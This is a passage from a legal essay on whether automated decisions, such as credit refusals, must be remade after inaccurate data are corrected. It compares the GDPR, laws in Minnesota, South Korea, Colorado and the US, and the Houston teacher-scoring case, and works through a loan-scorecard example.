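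Both proposals would cover the score that COMPAS calculated from the answer to question 19, but not the answer itself, which a person gave. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's right, the prison would have had to explain why an evaluator's impression was an acceptable basis for the score when the official disciplinary record was already an input, and whether two evaluators would usually give the same answer about the same man. The fall from 8 to 1 would have made these questions hard to dismiss, since an impression that changes the score that much needs a better defence than one that changes it by half a point. The prison could still have kept the score after hearing his objections. Under the reversed burden, it would have had to correct the score or stop using it, unless it could show why its interest in the old score prevailed even though its own coordinator had written that the answer should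 be changed.

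## Must the decision be made again once the data are corrected?

When the bank deletes the stranger's missed payment, the loan applicant's file is correct, but she still has no loan. Article 16 of the GDPR requires a controller to correct inaccurate data but doesn't mention decisions already based on them. Even if the right to correction covers scores and the bank changes hers from 518 to 558, the refusal stands until the bank withdraws it. The GDPR's duty of accuracy protects her next application, since a bank that knowingly used the false entry again would breach it. To have the refused application reconsidered, she has to contest the decision, which Article 22(3) allows only if no human was meaningfully involved.

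### Four ways to answer a challenge

Article 22(3) doesn't specify what a controller must do with a challenge. Presumably the controller must at least consider it, but could then refuse the loan applicant again. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that a challenge can aim either to cancel a decision, leaving none in place, or to replace it with another. Cancellation is enough for a man whose bank closed his account, but the loan applicant needs a replacement, because without a new decision she gets no loan.

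Four ways of making a new decision have been described. Which of them the law requires depends on whether the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision apply together or separately.

| Who makes the new decision | What an explanation of the old one is worth | Can she contest the new one under Article 22(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who ignores the system | Almost nothing | No |
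| A person who takes the system's assessment into account | It helps her argue that the old score is unreliable | No |
| The system, after a person has checked the inputs and the processing | It directs the checker to the entry | Yes |
| The system alone | It helps only if somebody corrects the entry first | Yes |

In the first case, her bank statements matter and the 558 points don't. In the second, the reviewer may still see the score of 518, and he will judge it differently if he knows that an entry the bank has since deleted accounted for 40 of the missing points. The fourth is the cheapest for the bank, but if it runs the system again before correcting the entry, the score will be 518 again.

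In the first two rows, once a person has made the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so she loses the Article 22 safeguards against it. Wachter and colleagues considered all four readings possible, but thought it probably most sensible to let people use the three safeguards separately. The Court of Justice did not choose between the four readings in either of its credit-scoring judgments.

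### Why a corrected error can come back

Suppose a phone company reported the stranger's debt to a credit agency, and the agency passed it on to two lenders. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects data must tell everyone it sent the data to, but need not tell whoever it got the data from.

If the applicant gets the first lender to correct the entry, the second lender never learns of it, and the agency's next update may put the entry back in the first lender's file. If the agency corrects the entry, both lenders should learn of it, but the debt is still in the phone company's books, and the company may report it again next month. Only a correction at the phone company reaches everyone, provided that each recipient corrects its own copy and passes the correction on. The applicant therefore needs to know where the entry came from, but a controller may know only who supplied it directly.

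Article 19 also doesn't require old decisions to be reconsidered. A lender that refused an applicant in March and learns of the correction in June must stop relying on the false entry, but the article doesn't oblige it to write to her or reopen her application.

### Laws with a right to a new result

Some laws outside the EU link the correction of data to a new decision, and Minnesota's is the most explicit. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, in force since 31 July 2025, a person whose data a controller has profiled for a significant decision may question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, she may have "the data corrected and the profiling decision reevaluated based upon the corrected data". The right isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions, so a clerk's involvement would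 not remove it.

She doesn't have to show that the error was decisive, because the re-evaluation will show whether it was, as a rerun would under Huang and Grote's proposal. A counterfactual can then help her find the error and check the new result, but she no longer has to produce one to get the decision re-evaluated.

The law does provide for counterfactuals, though. Where feasible, the controller must tell her what she might have done to get a different decision and what she might do in future. The first is more useful for finding errors because it can include things she can no longer change, such as a missed payment.

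The Minnesota provision doesn't specify who determines that the data were inaccurate. Presumably the controller decides first, and it has 45 days to respond and may take another 45. If it refuses, the consumer can appeal within the same organisation, which again has 45 days and may take 60 more. The process can therefore last up to 195 days, plus the time she needs to write the appeal, after which she can only complain to the state's Attorney General. The Act's exemptions may also exclude some lenders.

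South Korea has a similar right for credit. Under Article 36-2 of the *Credit Information Use and Protection Act* (February 2020 version), a person can ask a credit rating company, and certain lenders, whether they assessed her automatically. If they did, she can ask for the result, the key criteria and an overview of the information used. She can also submit information in her favour and, if she thinks the underlying information is inaccurate or out of date, request its correction and "a re-calculation of the results". The Korea Legislation Research Institute still lists the article in a newer version of the Act.

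The company may reject the request on certain grounds, including that granting it would make the business relationship difficult to establish or maintain. A lender could interpret this ground very broadly, since it could claim that a relationship with any customer it doesn't want would be difficult.

Two other Korean rules would help the loan applicant more than their EU counterparts. When a credit company checks a disputed entry, it must delete or correct data that prove "incorrect or unverifiable". If both banks have destroyed their records of an old payment, the company must delete the entry, whereas on Häuselmann and Custers' reading of EU law it would stay. The company must also tell everyone who received the data in the previous six months, and anyone else the applicant names, of any correction or deletion.

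Koreans may gain little from this. Asia Business Daily's *Don't Request Credit Score Correction When Taking a Loan* reports a study by the National Assembly's research office, which found that the vast majority of citizens had never used their rights to see their credit score, have it explained or object to it.

*Québec Privacy Law Reform*, a guide by the law firm BLG, describes a right in Québec to be informed of automated decision-making and to submit observations about it. Someone whose data are wrong can use this right to point out the error, but it is weaker than a right to a recalculation.

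### The American credit file

American credit law has had most of these steps for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the refusal rests on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, and she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days. If she disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to reinvestigate and must correct or delete whatever proves inaccurate or can't be verified.

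For the applicant whose report lists a stranger's missed payment, stated reasons may work better than the closest counterfactual. If the lender ranked its reasons by how many points each input took away, the missed payment would come first with 40, followed by her credit applications with 30 and her debt with 12. She would then know which entry to look for in the report. The official commentary on the rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and she would need only the first.

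Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit reporting agency may restore a deleted entry only if the company that reported it certifies that it is complete and accurate. The agency must then tell the consumer within five business days. The consumer can also have the agency tell lenders about a deletion if they received the consumer's report in the previous six months.

Neither Act makes the lender decide again. In the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study, about four in five of the people who found a potentially important error got their report changed, but the study did not track whether anyone previously refused a loan then got it. A person whose score improved would have had to apply again.

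Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's AI Act of 2024. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other fields, and applies when a system's output materially influences a decision, whether or not a human also took part. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask how to see and correct the data used, and can also request human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

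The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. This is the second of the four ways in the table. But the Act does not require correcting "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so a lender would have to remove the false missed payment but could leave the score of 518 in place. A counterfactual showing that the score would be 558 without the entry would be useful in such a review.

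The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a company that couldn't explain them accurately would be breaking the law. On request, the company would also have to name each source of the data, including the original source behind any data broker. A person needs this information to stop an error from returning. A lender that already sends the federal notice would not have to send a second one, as long as it adds the information about the system and the new rights. The department scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

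In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy organisation EPIC criticises the Act for exempting many industries and not letting people sue under it. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed.

### Why Houston would not recalculate a score

The words "commercially reasonable" may matter a great deal, because an institution can have a good reason for not recalculating. Houston's school district gave its teachers such a reason. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many of them with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. Roughly, the program compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the Texas average, then divided the difference by its standard error. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" expectations. The district aimed to retain no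 more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas reproduces the answer to a frequently asked question, "Why can't my value-added analysis be recalculated?" The answer was that a change for one teacher would mean running the analysis again for the whole district, which the district would have to pay for and which might change every other teacher's report.

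The teachers were therefore in a worse position than the loan applicant. Each got a list of the students linked to her and the share of their teaching she was responsible for, so she might well notice a child she had never taught. But she could not work out what effect the mistake had on her score, because SAS kept its method secret even from the district. The teachers' expert had much better access to the code and still could not reproduce the scores. A small mistake could also matter, because −2.01 and −1.99 fell into different categories, although the expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

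The court had a precedent about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed for drug use because of urine tests. Their samples had been destroyed and could not be retested, so an appeal court overturned the dismissals. On 4 May 2017 the Houston court agreed with the teachers that they were likewise entitled to test the accuracy of their scores. It refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, though it rejected their other claims. In the court's view, SAS could keep its secrets, but the district should then not use them to dismiss people. The court did not find that any particular score was wrong, and the case never came to trial.

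The parties settled that October. The district agreed not to use the scores to terminate a teacher who can't independently test or challenge them, according to the teachers' union in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also paid $237,000 in legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017). The remedy was therefore to decide without the score, the first of the four ways.

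The district's objection to the cost of rerunning the analysis for every complaint is fair, but it could have collected a year's corrections and run the analysis once. The chance that other reports might change is a poor reason to leave them as they were, because if an error in one teacher's data affected them, they were slightly wrong too.

Other decisions have a milder form of this problem. One example in the Colorado draft is an employer whose system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a corrected file moves somebody from twelfth place to ninth, the applicant in tenth place drops out, and may already have had the interview. The employer would do better to interview eleven people than to rerun the ranking for everybody. A lender's scorecard doesn't have this difficulty, since one applicant's points don't depend on anyone else's.

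### Running the loan application again

Suppose the lender agrees to run the application again six months after the refusal. It has since raised its pass mark from 540 to 560. The applicant has since borrowed €10,000 from a more expensive lender, so her debt is now €16,000 and she has four recent credit applications instead of three. The lender has to choose which model to use and which day's facts to put into it.

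| Inputs | Model from the day of the refusal (pass mark 540) | Today's model (pass mark 560) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, with the false missed payment | 518, refused | 518, refused |
| Corrected, as things stood on the day | 558, approved | 558, refused |
| Corrected, as things stand today | 528, refused | 528, refused |

Of the four runs on corrected data, only the one that uses the old model and the facts from the day of the original decision gives her the loan. That run shows what the lender would have decided with the right data, which is what she wants to know. If the lender puts today's facts into today's model, it is in effect processing a new application. It will refuse her and will probably tell her that the error made no difference.

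The bottom row is especially unfair, because she took on the extra debt only after the wrongful refusal. Still, a lender can reasonably object that it would be lending now, to somebody who owes €16,000. The lender might treat the new loan as a replacement for the expensive one, so that her debt counts as €6,000 again. With four credit applications, she would then have 548 points, enough under the old pass mark. Software won't make that adjustment unless somebody sets it up to, so a person is useful here even when the system makes the decision.

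It seems sensible to separate whether the refusal was a mistake from how to remedy it. Running the old model on the correct facts from that time settles the first question. The remedy depends on present circumstances and the kind of decision. A lender can offer the loan on the original terms, and a benefits office can pay arrears, but nobody can give a prisoner back six months. Where it is too late for a new decision, the old model's result on the correct facts is still evidence for a compensation claim.

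The corrected data may also lead to another refusal. Suppose the applicant earns €25,000 and the lender recorded this correctly. She had 498 points with the false entry and has 538 without it, so the old model refuses her both times. The first explanation would have given €35,500 as the income she needed, but after the correction she needs only €25,500. The lender should therefore compute a new explanation with every new refusal, since the old one now overstates the extra income she needs by €10,000.

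### What the lender has to keep

The explanation given with the refusal means that the old model would have approved the applicant if her recorded data had not included the missed payment. The new run may use a different model or other changed data, so she can rely on being approved only if the lender has kept the same model and changed nothing in her data except the missed payment.

If the lender has changed the model, the explanation may still be right, and how likely that is depends partly on how far her corrected score is above the pass mark. Without the missed payment she has 558 points, so she would still be approved at any pass mark up to 558. The closest counterfactual, an income of €35,500, gives exactly 540 and would fail if the pass mark rose by one point. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the same weakness in neural networks. A person's true data have no particular reason to lie just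 past the boundary, so an approval based on corrected data may often be more likely to hold after a model change than their results suggest. She can't tell how large her margin is unless the letter includes the points.

To keep the scorecard model in the loan example, the lender only has to store seven numbers: the starting points, five weights and the pass mark. For a neural network, it must store a much larger file, together with the code that prepares the inputs and fills in missing values. If one of the inputs is a credit agency's score, the agency has to keep its old formula too. Once a German bank has switched to the new SCHUFA score, for example, it can faithfully re-run an earlier decision only if SCHUFA can still calculate the old score from corrected data.

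Legal duties to keep records may not ensure that a decision can be rerun on corrected data. Colorado will require companies to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision, and these may include version identifiers and change logs. An auditor could use a version number to identify the model that refused an applicant, but rerunning the decision would require the model itself.

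A lender that doesn't want to archive its models could instead compute the complete list of single-input counterfactuals on the day of each decision and store that. If the false missed payment is the only error, the list shows whether correcting it would have changed the decision, and the lender would have difficulty disputing its own dated record. If two inputs are wrong, the list may not cover the combination, and the old model is needed. A lender that has kept neither can't show that its refusal would have survived the correction. It is in much the same position as the air traffic controllers' employer after the samples were gone, although the constitutional rule that saved the controllers' jobs binds public bodies and not private lenders.
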